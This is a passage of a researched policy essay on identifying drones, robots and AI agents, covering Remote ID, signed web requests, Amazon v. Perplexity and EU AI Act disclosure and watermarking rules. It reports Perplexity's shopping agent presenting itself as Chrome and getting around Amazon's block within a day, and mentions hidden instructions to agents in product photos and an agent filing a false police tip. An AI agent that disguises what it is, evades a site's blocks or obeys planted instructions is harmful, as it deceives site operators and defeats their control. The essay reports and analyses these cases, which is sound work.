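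Brennan relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the government for collecting 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. Pillard distinguished that case partly by the amount of information involved. Recreational pilots averaged seven flights a month, totaling about 94 minutes, and their drones' signals reached only nearby receivers. The FAA had also dropped an earlier plan to have private companies log flight data for it over the internet, and it restricted access to owners' names.

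These reasons depend on how the government uses the system, and the court left pilots free to challenge particular uses. If a city installed receivers on hundreds of roofs and stored every message, its data would be closer to the phone records in *Carpenter*. The FAA's wider sharing policy has already weakened one of the court's reasons, although officials still need an investigation or a threat to critical infrastructure to justify a request.

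The decision would also be a poor precedent for a rule requiring personal AI agents to broadcast an identifier. Elena flies her drone for an hour or two a month in a public park. Her shopping assistant might run all day and deal with her pharmacy and her bank, so a log of its activity would reveal far more about her than a log of her flights.

### Two days to find an owner

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024) found that the tribal, state and local police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The sample was small and not meant to represent the whole country, but the FAA agreed that it should provide better guidance.

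Police who received a drone's serial number had to ask an FAA agent for the owner's name. In January 2024 the whole country had 25 such agents, who also worked on matters such as drug smuggling. They typically replied within 48 hours. An average recreational flight lasts about 13 minutes, according to figures in *Brennan*. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked about this procedure said it would significantly delay their response.

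The FAA was developing an interface that would let police search the register immediately, and the Department of Homeland Security was working on an app to connect to it. Neither project had a timetable, and the FAA couldn't start testing its interface without the app. In late 2024, Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool* reported that local police still couldn't search the register themselves. In June 2025, an executive order, *Restoring American Airspace Sovereignty*, directed the FAA to work towards automatic, real-time access for federal, state and local agencies.

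Pilots had trouble with the rule too. It was due to apply to them from 16 September 2023, but the FAA acknowledged that many would find compliance "difficult or impossible" by then and delayed penalties until March 2024. GAO looked at how police and industry could use Remote ID but didn't measure how many pilots complied.

Companies that want to run large fleets of delivery drones told GAO that a local radio signal isn't enough to manage traffic, which requires live data from a network. Manufacturers were reluctant to install both systems, partly because of interference. DRONELIFE reports that a 2024 law requires the FAA to decide whether a network-based system could satisfy the rule instead. Such a system would probably also help the police, who wouldn't have to be near the drone. But it would bring back the central collection of flight data, whose absence helped persuade the court in *Brennan*.

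### Signs that people can see or hear

Bystanders should be able to tell that a machine is driving itself without using an app, and a light on the machine is one way to show them. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lights that come on when the car's automated system is driving and go off when the driver takes over. The approvals allowed the company to use the lights but didn't require other manufacturers to install them.

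A police officer who sees a driver reading a newspaper could tell from a lit lamp on the car that it was driving itself. China's robot code and a drone's serial number don't show whether a person or software is in control, because neither changes when control passes from a person to software. The lamp doesn't show whose car it is, so a witness to an accident still needs the number plate.

Delivery robots can carry more detailed signs because they move slowly and people can get close to them. A 2017 Virginia law requires each robot to have a clearly visible plate with its owner's name and contact details and its own identification number. If a robot blocked a wheelchair ramp, anyone could call the company that owns it. Mr Luo would have found such a plate more useful than a code that led him to the factory. Plates work less well for robots owned by individuals, who may not want their names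 and phone numbers on display.

AiSeek reports that in December 2026 China's industry ministry proposed an ethics standard for humanoid robots that work closely with people, for example in childcare or elder care, which would require the robots to keep reminding people that they are robots. Audible reminders could help someone with dementia, or someone who hears the robot from another room, though they seem unnecessary for a metal machine with visible joints. The proposal is one of nine standards on 18-month timetables, so it is unlikely to take effect soon.

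### Why hardware is easier to number

A manufacturer can attach an identity code to a robot before it leaves the factory. If robots with the same code later appear in Wuhan and Chengdu at the same moment, at least one of the codes must be false. A software agent can run in both cities at once, so finding its code in both would not show that either was false. Making another robot also takes money and materials.

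People can also notice when a physical machine has no identifier. If a drone hovers over a stadium and no receiver picks up a message from it, the police have a reason to investigate even without knowing whose it is, whereas an unlabelled request to a website gives no such warning. Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID might help the FBI separate registered drones from unregistered ones that could be there for a criminal purpose.

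However, a robot's behaviour depends heavily on software that its manufacturer or owner can quickly replace. China's standard requires a robot to be retested when it is fitted with a new arm. A new AI model could change the robot's behaviour more than a new arm would, but the robot's identity code would stay the same. 陈 lists software updates among the situations where responsibility is unclear. One solution would be to record each update under the robot's identity code, with its version and installation time, so that an investigator could determine what software the robot was running when it hit Mr Luo.

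Such records would also help find faults that affect several brands. Suppose three manufacturers install the same navigation software, and an update makes robots misjudge their distance from glass doors. The codes would divide the resulting accidents among three companies and perhaps a dozen models, so each manufacturer might see only a few unexplained collisions. An authority that could search the records by software version would see the pattern much sooner.

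It is harder to record who was in command. A drone's serial number leads to its registered owner, but as Pillard notes, someone else may be flying it. Remote ID partly makes up for this by showing where the control station is, which helps if a person is flying the drone from there. If an AI agent is flying it, the police may find only an unattended computer. Control of a humanoid robot can likewise pass in a single day from its own software to its owner's AI agent to a human operator in another city, while its 29-digit identifier stays the same.

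## How an agent identifies itself to a website, and the Amazon v. Perplexity case

A robot or drone can carry an identifying number on its body, but a visitor to a website sends only a request, which is a short piece of text that asks for a page or submits a form. Until recently, the only name in that text was one the sender could choose freely.

### A name that anyone can copy

Each request a browser sends includes a line called User-Agent, which gives the browser's name and version. Any program can copy Chrome's line, which is a little over a hundred characters long.

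Chrome's own line includes names associated with Firefox and Safari, because many sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, according to Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*. Browser makers copy established names so that their users get the full page. Vivaldi, a smaller browser, mostly sends Chrome's line, and Brave often does something similar. An agent that sends Chrome's line is therefore following a common practice among honest browser makers.

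Network addresses are harder to fake than names. TollBit (2026), which sells websites tools for dealing with AI bots, reports that Google's browsing agent calls itself Google-Agent and that Google publishes the addresses the agent uses. A site can check whether a visitor using that name comes from one of those addresses. But this doesn't work for an agent built into someone's browser, because its requests come from the same home connection as the user's own.

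### Signing a request

In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google propose adding a digital signature to each request. Their draft is part of Web Bot Auth, an effort at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing chosen parts of a web request.

Suppose Tomas asks an assistant to buy him a kettle. The assistant's provider owns the domain assistant.example. It publishes its public key in a key directory, which is a file at a fixed address on its domain. The newer version of the IETF draft defines the format of this file and a line called Signature-Agent, which tells a site where to find it. A slightly simplified request to a shop might look like this:

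| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `GET /kettles` | The page the assistant wants |
| `Host: shop.example` | The shop's domain |
| `User-Agent: KettleFinder/2.1` | The old self-declared name, which proves nothing |
| `Signature-Agent: "assistant.example"` | The domain that publishes the public key |
| `Signature-Input: ("@authority" "signature-agent")` | The signed fields: the shop's domain and the Signature-Agent line |
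| `created=1796472000; expires=1796472060` | Signed at noon UTC on 5 December 2026 and valid for one minute |
| `keyid="k17"` | Which key in the directory to use |
| `nonce="f83b"` | A value used only once |
| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | The purpose of the signature |
| `Signature: h5Xq…` | The signature itself |

The provider's software signs the two fields together with the times, key name, nonce and tag. The shop's software fetches the key directory from assistant.example, or uses a saved copy, and finds key k17. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request as it arrived and checks the signature against it. Finally, it checks that the minute hasn't run out and that it hasn't seen the nonce before.

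An impostor who types "assistant.example" into a request fails this check without the secret key. A thief who copies Tomas's request and sends it to another shop also fails, because the domain no longer matches. If the thief sends it to the same shop an hour later, it has expired. If the thief sends it there before the minute is up, the shop can detect the copy only by its repeated nonce, so it has to store the nonces it has received.

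The provider revokes a leaked key by removing it from the directory, but a shop that uses a saved copy of the directory will keep accepting the key until it fetches the directory again.

The design is still a draft. The June version replaced a March version that had no formal standing in the IETF's standards process. According to TollBit, Google is already experimenting with the protocol.

### What a valid signature proves

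The shop learns that somebody with the secret key for assistant.example signed the request within the last minute. That is enough to recognise a provider it already trusts, but not to tell whether an unfamiliar one is honest, because a fraudster can buy a new domain for a few dollars and sign every request validly.

A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let a provider publish a card with its identity, its agent's purpose, the expected rate of requests and its keys. Providers would write their own cards, and nobody would vet agents before they appeared, because the registry that the draft establishes only lists the fields a card may contain. Shops would need another way to learn which domains to trust. Many would probably rely on the companies that already filter their traffic, which would give those companies a lot of influence over which agents can use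 the web.

Nor does the signature show that Tomas wanted a kettle. To check his consent, the shop would need something like Estonia's mandates.

The signature in the example also doesn't cover the page address or any order form. Encryption protects these on the way to the shop, but a company that handles the shop's traffic could still change them. The provider could prevent this by also signing a fingerprint of the form.

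If all copies of the assistant use key k17, the shop can't tell which one sent the request. Companies commonly share credentials internally. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared access keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. Giving each copy a separate key would solve this, but with the same loss of privacy as Drake's permanent identifiers.

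Signing requests is harder when the agent runs in a user's browser, because somebody will extract the provider's secret key if every copy of the browser contains it. The provider would have to sign each request on its own servers or give each copy a short-lived key. Both options take more work than copying a User-Agent line.

### Directories of agents

Agents also need to find other agents and tools, and several directories exist for this. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compare five of them. They differ in who vouches for an entry:

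| Directory | What it lists | Who vouches for an entry |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Tools and data services that agents can connect to | The publisher, who logs in with an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and must prove control of a domain to use its name |
| A2A Agent Cards | An agent's skills and login requirements, in a file on its own site | The agent's operator |
| AGNTCY | Agents' skills, with records spread over many servers | The publisher, whose signature shows that nobody has altered the record |
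| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Agents that an organisation manages | The organisation |
| NANDA | Facts about agents, backed by credentials | Whoever issued each credential |

Entries in the first three rest mainly on the publisher's word. AGNTCY protects best against tampering because it computes each record's name from the record's contents, so any change produces a different name. But a publisher can still sign a false description. Entra is useful to a company that wants to control its own agents, but less useful to a shop dealing with strangers. NANDA could provide independent evidence, such as a testing laboratory's certification that an agent respected spending limits, but the shop would have to know and trust the laboratory.

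Otsuka and colleagues note that MCP, the protocol behind the first directory, deliberately leaves identity out of its scope. They also find that A2A's signatures protect an agent's card from alteration but do not specify how long the agent's access lasts or what its user consented to.

The IETF discussed some of these gaps at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan recounts that two working groups, OAuth (delegated access) and WIMSE (the identity of running software), met jointly and discussed an ambiguity in OAuth's client identifiers, which can refer to a program or to one running copy of it. Participants in another session, called AUDIT, considered how to trace delegation and interactions between agents. AUDIT was a "Birds of a Feather" session, which IETF participants use to explore a topic that may need a new working group, so work on tracing delegation is at an earlier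 stage than work on signed requests.

### What deployed agents do

The most detailed survey of current practice is still the index by Staufer and colleagues, which covers 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 business products. It records 45 facts about each, including how it identifies itself and how it behaves on websites. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosure by default for 21 of the 30, and six used names like Chrome's.

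Browser agents deserve the most attention because they can buy things and often work inside the user's logged-in accounts. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that they also had the least public safety documentation, with 64% of the relevant entries blank, compared with 43% for chat applications. Staufer adds that no established standards exist for how agents should behave on the web.

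The nearest thing is robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages it doesn't want automated visitors to fetch. Google-Agent identifies itself clearly, but it "generally ignores" these files, according to Google documentation quoted by TollBit. Google's reason is that a person asked for the page, so the agent isn't crawling the web by itself. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is about both whether an agent identifies itself and whether it respects a site's wishes.

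### Amazon's complaint about Comet

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in assistant. A user can tell the assistant to buy something on Amazon, and it clicks through the ordinary website while logged in to the user's account.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's version of events. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. It agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms. In August 2025, Amazon found the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopping in customers' accounts while identifying itself as Chrome. Perplexity refused to change this, so Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

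In the letter, Amazon demanded that Perplexity identify Comet's agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In its complaint, quoted in *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon accuses Perplexity of sending concealed commands that "falsely represented themselves as requests from authenticated, logged-in customers".

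The accusation is stronger against the agent than against the browser. Amazon had asked Perplexity directly to identify the agent, and the quick workaround suggests that Perplexity wanted to avoid Amazon's block as well as compatibility problems. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent line that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. In Perplexity's defence, the requests came from logged-in customers' accounts, and other browsers also use Chrome's name.

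Perplexity replied that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers in any relevant sense (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The broader principle behind this reply, according to *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, is that a browser is the user's agent, so people may choose software that blocks advertisements, translates a page or clicks for them, even if the site's owner objects. On this view, Amazon has no more right to know that software pressed "buy" than to know that a blind customer uses a screen reader.

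### The rulings

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in her view, a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's.

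Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court paused the injunction before it took effect on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Civil-liberties groups backed the appeal in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The browser maker Mozilla joined the EFF's brief.

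On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes and explains the court's reasoning, which depends on the meaning of "access". The CFAA applies to whoever accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. The assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it can't access anything under the CFAA. The users accessed Amazon through their own computers, so Perplexity probably didn't access it.

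This distinguished the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), on which Amazon had relied. In that case, the same court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had blocked it and sent it a warning letter. The judges in Amazon's case also worried that its theory could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. The CFAA is partly a criminal law, and courts interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

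The weak point in this reasoning is how much Perplexity does. Comet sends the user's instructions to Perplexity's servers, where a model works out the next step and returns a command. The browser on the user's computer then sends the request to Amazon. Amazon's lawyer argued in court that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, so the user couldn't be acting alone. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* answers that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer, and that Amazon would presumably object just as much.

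That answer is persuasive when the user has asked for the purchase. According to the same analysis, though, a company could also send its own commands through people's browsers, for purposes they never requested. Most people would then blame the company, although the requests would still come from the users' computers. A test based only on where a request comes from can't distinguish the two cases. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at what providers do, and to hold them responsible if they exceed a limit that nobody has yet defined.

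### After the appeal

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing on 18 August that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents and should be able to set the terms on which agents enter (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The ruling covered only "access" under the hacking laws, on the evidence then before the court, and didn't establish that agents may hide what they are. It left open other claims against Perplexity, and a footnote preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service for users, which require agents to identify themselves.

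Amazon has since shifted toward contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). In the complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Such evidence could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on who sent what to Amazon. The suit is back in the district court and the injunction is no longer in force, but Amazon can still try to block Comet by technical means.

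Contract law may put customers in a worse position. If Tomas accepts Amazon's terms and then sends an unidentified agent, he may be the one who breaks them, even though Perplexity chose the name the agent uses. He probably hasn't read the terms and may not know what a User-Agent line is. Goldman warns that people could face legal risks merely for not checking the rules of each site they visit.

### Disclosure as a way to shut out rivals

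A website can block a visitor it knows is an agent, and a shop may want to block an agent that serves its customers well. Suppose a shop shows a sponsored kettle for $45 above an equally good one for $32. A customer might buy the first, but the customer's agent would probably pick the second. The shop would then lose the advertiser's fee and its cut of the extra $13.

In its appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Amazon's own letter gives this accusation some support, since Amazon complains there that Comet may bypass recommendations based on a customer's shopping history. Customers who choose Comet may want to bypass those recommendations.

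Amazon's security arguments are stronger, since a seller could hide instructions to agents in a product photo. The letter also cites reports of attackers using Comet to steal data. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* accepts that the danger is real but notes that ordinary browsers have serious flaws too, and asks whether Amazon also worries about browser makers that are slow to fix them. That is a fair reply to a demand for a total ban, but Amazon would still have good reason to want to know which purchases came from an agent with a newly discovered flaw.

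Amazon's treatment of Meta's assistant, Muse, suggests that an agent wouldn't gain access just by identifying itself. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September and complained, among other things, that it doesn't identify itself. But Constantin reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse altogether, and that its spokesperson said such applications should respect a business's decision about "whether or not to participate". She compared them to delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement to take orders for it. The comparison is weaker for an agent that uses the customer's own account, since restaurants don't usually ask whether customers chose their meals themselves.

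If shops turn away agents that identify themselves while disguised ones get through, providers will keep disguising their agents. Signed requests could make this worse, because they would let a shop reliably block a particular competitor's agent and admit a partner's. But they would also let a shop admit careful providers and block only those whose agents cause trouble, which it can't do safely when any program can copy another's name.

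Amazon detected both Comet and Muse without their makers' help, so it may need compulsory disclosure less than a small shop that can't afford to analyse its traffic. The small shop is also less likely to have its own agent to protect from competition. A rule could therefore let any site ask whether a visitor is an agent, while requiring the largest platforms to apply the same published conditions to competitors' agents as to their own. Warner's bill takes roughly this approach for registered providers.

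Agents could also carry credentials that don't name their provider. An independent body would test agents for safety and issue credentials to those that passed. A shop could then require the credential but couldn't use it to single out Perplexity's agents. If an agent caused a problem, the shop would have to ask the issuer whose it was. A provider that sent many distinctive requests might still be recognisable from its behaviour.

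## The European Union's duties to disclose AI and mark its output

A shop that wants to know whether a visitor is software has to rely on its terms of service, its own detection or the visitor's honesty. People in the European Union have more protection under Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Companies that supply AI systems must make sure people know when they are dealing with one, and must put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video their systems generate.

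### Which texts are final

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but Article 50 has applied only since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendments postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but largely left Article 50 on schedule. Only companies whose generators were on the market before 2 August were given more time, until 2 December 2026, to start marking output. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI was not delayed, and nobody has to go back and mark content generated before August.

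The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets this short article in its 50-page *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines replaced a draft from May, as Faegre Drinker (2026) notes, so commentary on that draft may be out of date. The translations weren't ready in July, so the European Commission (2026) approved only the guidelines' content then. Its web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

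A code of practice gives more practical advice on marking. The code is also final, but voluntary, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (10 June 2026).

### A phone call, an email and a form

Suppose Ines Duarte, who lives in Lisbon, is planning her father's birthday party in Lyon. She asks a start-up's AI agent to phone a restaurant, email a singer she has never met, and reserve a parking space through an online form that only software reads.

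Article 50(1) requires the start-up, as the provider, to design the agent so that people learn they are interacting with an AI no later than when the interaction begins. Ines has no duty under Article 50(1). The rule also protects people who never chose the agent, such as the restaurant's staff and the singer. The European Commission mentions agents that make bookings, manage correspondence or negotiate contracts with other people.

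The agent should say at the start of a phone call that it is an AI. A distinctive tone isn't enough by itself. If the waiter who answers passes the phone to the manager, the agent has to disclose again, because the duty applies to each person's first interaction. It must also disclose if the manager asks whether the caller is human.

The email could carry a label at the top. If Ines read the agent's draft properly and sent it herself, the singer would be dealing with her, and the duty wouldn't apply. It isn't enough that Ines could have checked the email. This distinction is sensible but hard to enforce, because neither the singer nor the start-up can easily tell whether Ines read the draft or just pressed "send".

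Article 50(1) doesn't require disclosure on the parking form, because it protects people and nobody reads the form. The same is true when an agent clicks through an ordinary online shop. Article 50(1) therefore wouldn't have required Perplexity's agent to identify itself to Amazon's servers, though it would apply if the agent started chatting with a human customer service worker.

An agent often can't tell who will read what it submits. If the provider can't determine this in advance, the agent should, under the guidelines, disclose that it is an AI whenever a person is reasonably likely to read the submission. A comments box on the parking form could be enough to call for disclosure if the car park's staff read the comments.

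If the agent had sent its false tip to police in the EU instead of Philadelphia, the Act would probably have required disclosure, because detectives read such tips. The provider could argue that a one-way form isn't an "interaction", which the guidelines define as a two-way exchange, but the guidelines also count AI content that prompts a human response. The provider would have more trouble arguing that the agent was only taking part in a test, because the Act's exemption for testing before a product goes on the market doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

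Providers outside the EU have the same duties if people in the EU use their systems' output. An American AI travel agent that phones hotels in Lyon should therefore disclose that it is an AI, even if the company sells it only in the United States. The guidelines make an exception for incidental or unforeseeable use, but a company whose product books foreign holidays would have a weak case for claiming it.

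### When the AI is obvious

The start-up doesn't have to disclose that its agent is an AI if this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. This test comes from consumer law. The start-up first has to consider who is likely to encounter the agent, including people outside its target market, and then what an average member of that group would notice.

The European Commission interprets the exception narrowly and wants "almost no doubt left" about what the person is dealing with. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game if every player would recognise it as one. A realistic robotic pet and a helpdesk chatbot whose answers people might take for a human's don't qualify. Providers can't rely on the exception if the audience includes children, elderly people or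 others who may find the AI harder to recognise. Anybody might answer a restaurant's phone, so the start-up should assume that its agent has to disclose that it is an AI.

A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, such as an undercover AI agent, but not police chatbots that take reports from the public.

One objection to such a broad duty is that people stop noticing warnings they see everywhere. The guidelines acknowledge this problem, calling it "banner blindness", and say that one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. They call for reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companions. A notice is not enough if it appears only in the terms of service or vaguely describes the caller as an "assistant". This approach seems about right for a phone call, where the notice takes three seconds, but it may work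 less well for email if most of the messages in someone's inbox eventually carry the same label.

### Whether the agent has to name its principal

According to the guidelines, agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". An agent calling the restaurant should therefore say that it is an AI and that it is calling for Ines. Most of the agents indexed by Staufer and colleagues disclosed less than this by default. Naming Ines would also give the restaurant someone to contact if nobody turned up.

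But the legal basis for requiring the agent to name its principal is weak. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. Even the guidelines' passage on what a notice must contain mentions the agent's "artificial, non-human nature" but not the principal. If the agent disclosed that it was an AI but refused to say whom it was acting for, the start-up could argue that it had complied with the Act, and a court might agree. Cautious companies will probably name the principal anyway, since Faegre Drinker expects national authorities to use the guidelines as their main reference.

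The guidelines also don't specify how precisely the agent must identify the principal. The restaurant learns very little if the agent says only "I'm calling for a customer", but giving a full name can reveal too much. If Ines asks the agent to phone five clinics and compare prices for a medical test, none of them needs her name until she books. Giving it to all five would disclose something about her health for no benefit.

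The restaurant also wouldn't know whether the name was true. The guidelines encourage agents to prove their identity where feasible, and suggest the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app where people keep official credentials. The wallet could hold a signed statement that Ines had authorised the agent to make bookings, like a mandate in Estonia's system. The singer could perhaps check the statement through a link in the email, but a waiter on the phone would have to trust the agent.

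### What the marks have to achieve

Article 50(2) requires the provider of an AI system to put a machine-readable mark in the system's output and to give people outside the company a way to detect it.

The Act requires marking and detection to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". Suppose a newspaper tests one company's detector on 1,000 pictures from that company's generator and 1,000 photographs. The detector flags 990 of the generated pictures and wrongly flags two photographs. The newspaper then crops and compresses the same generated pictures, and the detector flags only 300.

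| Requirement | Meaning in the guidelines | In the newspaper's test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Distinguishes the provider's output from other content in normal conditions | Good: 99% found and 0.2% of photographs wrongly flagged |
| Robust | Still does so after common changes or deliberate attacks | Poor: 30% found after cropping and compression |
| Interoperable | Works across different companies' systems | Poor if the newspaper needs a separate tool for every generator |
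| Effective | Lets people recognise AI-generated content | Good for original files, poor for altered copies |

The guidelines set no pass mark for the four requirements. Providers have to meet them as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost, the type of content and the generally accepted state of the art. They don't have to use experimental techniques. However, technical feasibility doesn't depend on a company's resources, so a small provider can't call a standard technique infeasible just because it lacks engineers. The flexible wording lets the standard rise as the technology improves, but it also gives companies a lot of room to argue about what the standard requires.

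The Act exempts standard editing, changes that don't substantially alter the user's material, and systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. Correcting the spelling in Ines's own letter needs no mark, and the European Commission treats machine translation the same way. A summary of the letter does need a mark, and so does a photograph from which an AI has removed a guest, if the removal changes what the picture shows. Narrow exemptions also cover technical output that stays inside a company and some live content that nobody records.

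Article 50(4) separately requires professional users to put visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

### Signed metadata and hidden watermarks

The code of practice requires companies to use both digitally signed metadata and invisible watermarks because no single technique is good enough on its own, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) describes the requirement as at least two layers of marking where necessary, with detection tools open to users, authorities and researchers.

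Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that says how it was made and by whom. The best-known format is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google. If Ines's agent generates a picture for the party invitations, it works like this:

1. The image generator computes a fingerprint of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture.
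2. It writes a record with the fingerprint, the name of the tool and a statement that an AI made the picture.
3. The provider signs the record with its secret key and puts it in the file.
4. A guest's software checks the signature with the provider's public key, computes the fingerprint again and compares the two.

If someone swaps a face in the picture and leaves the old record in place, the fingerprints no longer match. An editing program that supports C2PA can instead add a second signed record that describes the change and refers to the first. The guidelines allow providers to use such histories but don't require them to keep one.

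The metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot of the invitation leaves out the record, and a website may strip it from an uploaded file, so a missing record doesn't show that a person made the picture. A watermark is hidden in the picture's pixels, so it can survive a screenshot, but it usually holds much less information. The two work well together if the watermark contains a reference number that leads to a stored copy of the signed record.

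Neither layer would normally identify Ines. The European Commission says that Article 50(2) focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content", and that providers shouldn't process information about the creator to mark content. This protects people who use AI to write about their illness or their government. But the mark on a threat or fake invoice would also show only that an AI produced it, and perhaps which company's AI, not who asked for it.

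The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to keep the marks, but a platform that only passes on other people's content has no duty under Article 50 to do so. China's rules are stricter on this point and require platforms to look for hidden labels and tell users about them.

Companies that release only a model, without a finished AI system, don't have to mark output either, although the Commission encourages them to build marking into the model. Someone who downloads an unmarked model and builds an agent to sell becomes the provider and has to add the marks, but a fraudster who does the same will leave them out.

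### Short text, software code and clicks

Text is harder to mark than pictures. A PDF can carry metadata, but the metadata is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email. A text watermark depends on patterns in word choice, so it needs a reasonably long passage. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a fallback in a draft of the code for cases where neither method is reliable. The provider could keep logs or fingerprints of its system's output and later check whether a passage came from it. An exact fingerprint would fail if someone changed one word. Full logs would work better, but they would also record what people had asked the AI to write.

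The first draft of the code, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), left open how to mark software code and very short texts, and noted that marking could reduce their quality. The July guidelines largely resolved this by excluding both from Article 50(2). Single words, image captions and short strings of numbers need no mark, and neither does software code, even if it contains comments in ordinary language.

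Most of what an agent does is also outside. The guidelines exclude web requests, browser actions, the agent's intermediate reasoning and messages that only other machines read. Ines's three tasks therefore come out differently under the two duties:

| Task | Tell the person (Article 50(1)) | Mark the output (Article 50(2)) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone the restaurant | Yes, aloud and at the start | Possibly not, if marking isn't technically feasible, nobody records the call and the staff know they are hearing an AI |
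| Email the singer | Yes, unless Ines reviews and sends the email herself | Yes, unless the text is very short |
| Fill in the parking form | No, if only software reads it | No |

The exclusion is reasonable for a law about deception, because a click doesn't deceive a reader. But it means an agent could deplete a shop's stock or fill a booking system with false reservations without producing anything its provider must mark under Article 50(2).

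### The EU's register of high-risk systems

The AI Act also provides for an EU database of high-risk AI systems, most of it open to the public. A system can be high-risk because it is used for one of the sensitive purposes the Act lists, such as choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, marking exams or deciding asylum claims. Before selling a system for most of these uses, the provider must enter its own name and contact details, the system's name and purpose, and the countries where it is available. Public bodies that use such systems must also register. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

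Most agents won't be in the database because booking restaurants, buying kettles and answering email aren't on the list of uses it covers. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be included. If the start-up sold that agent to 300 employers, the database would have one entry for the product. The entry wouldn't show which employer's copy had rejected a particular applicant, and the agent wouldn't have to present a registration number to anyone.

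General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because the same product can book a restaurant table and rank job applicants. Under the Act, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system, with the duty to register. An employer might do this without realising it by asking an AI office assistant to sort CVs.

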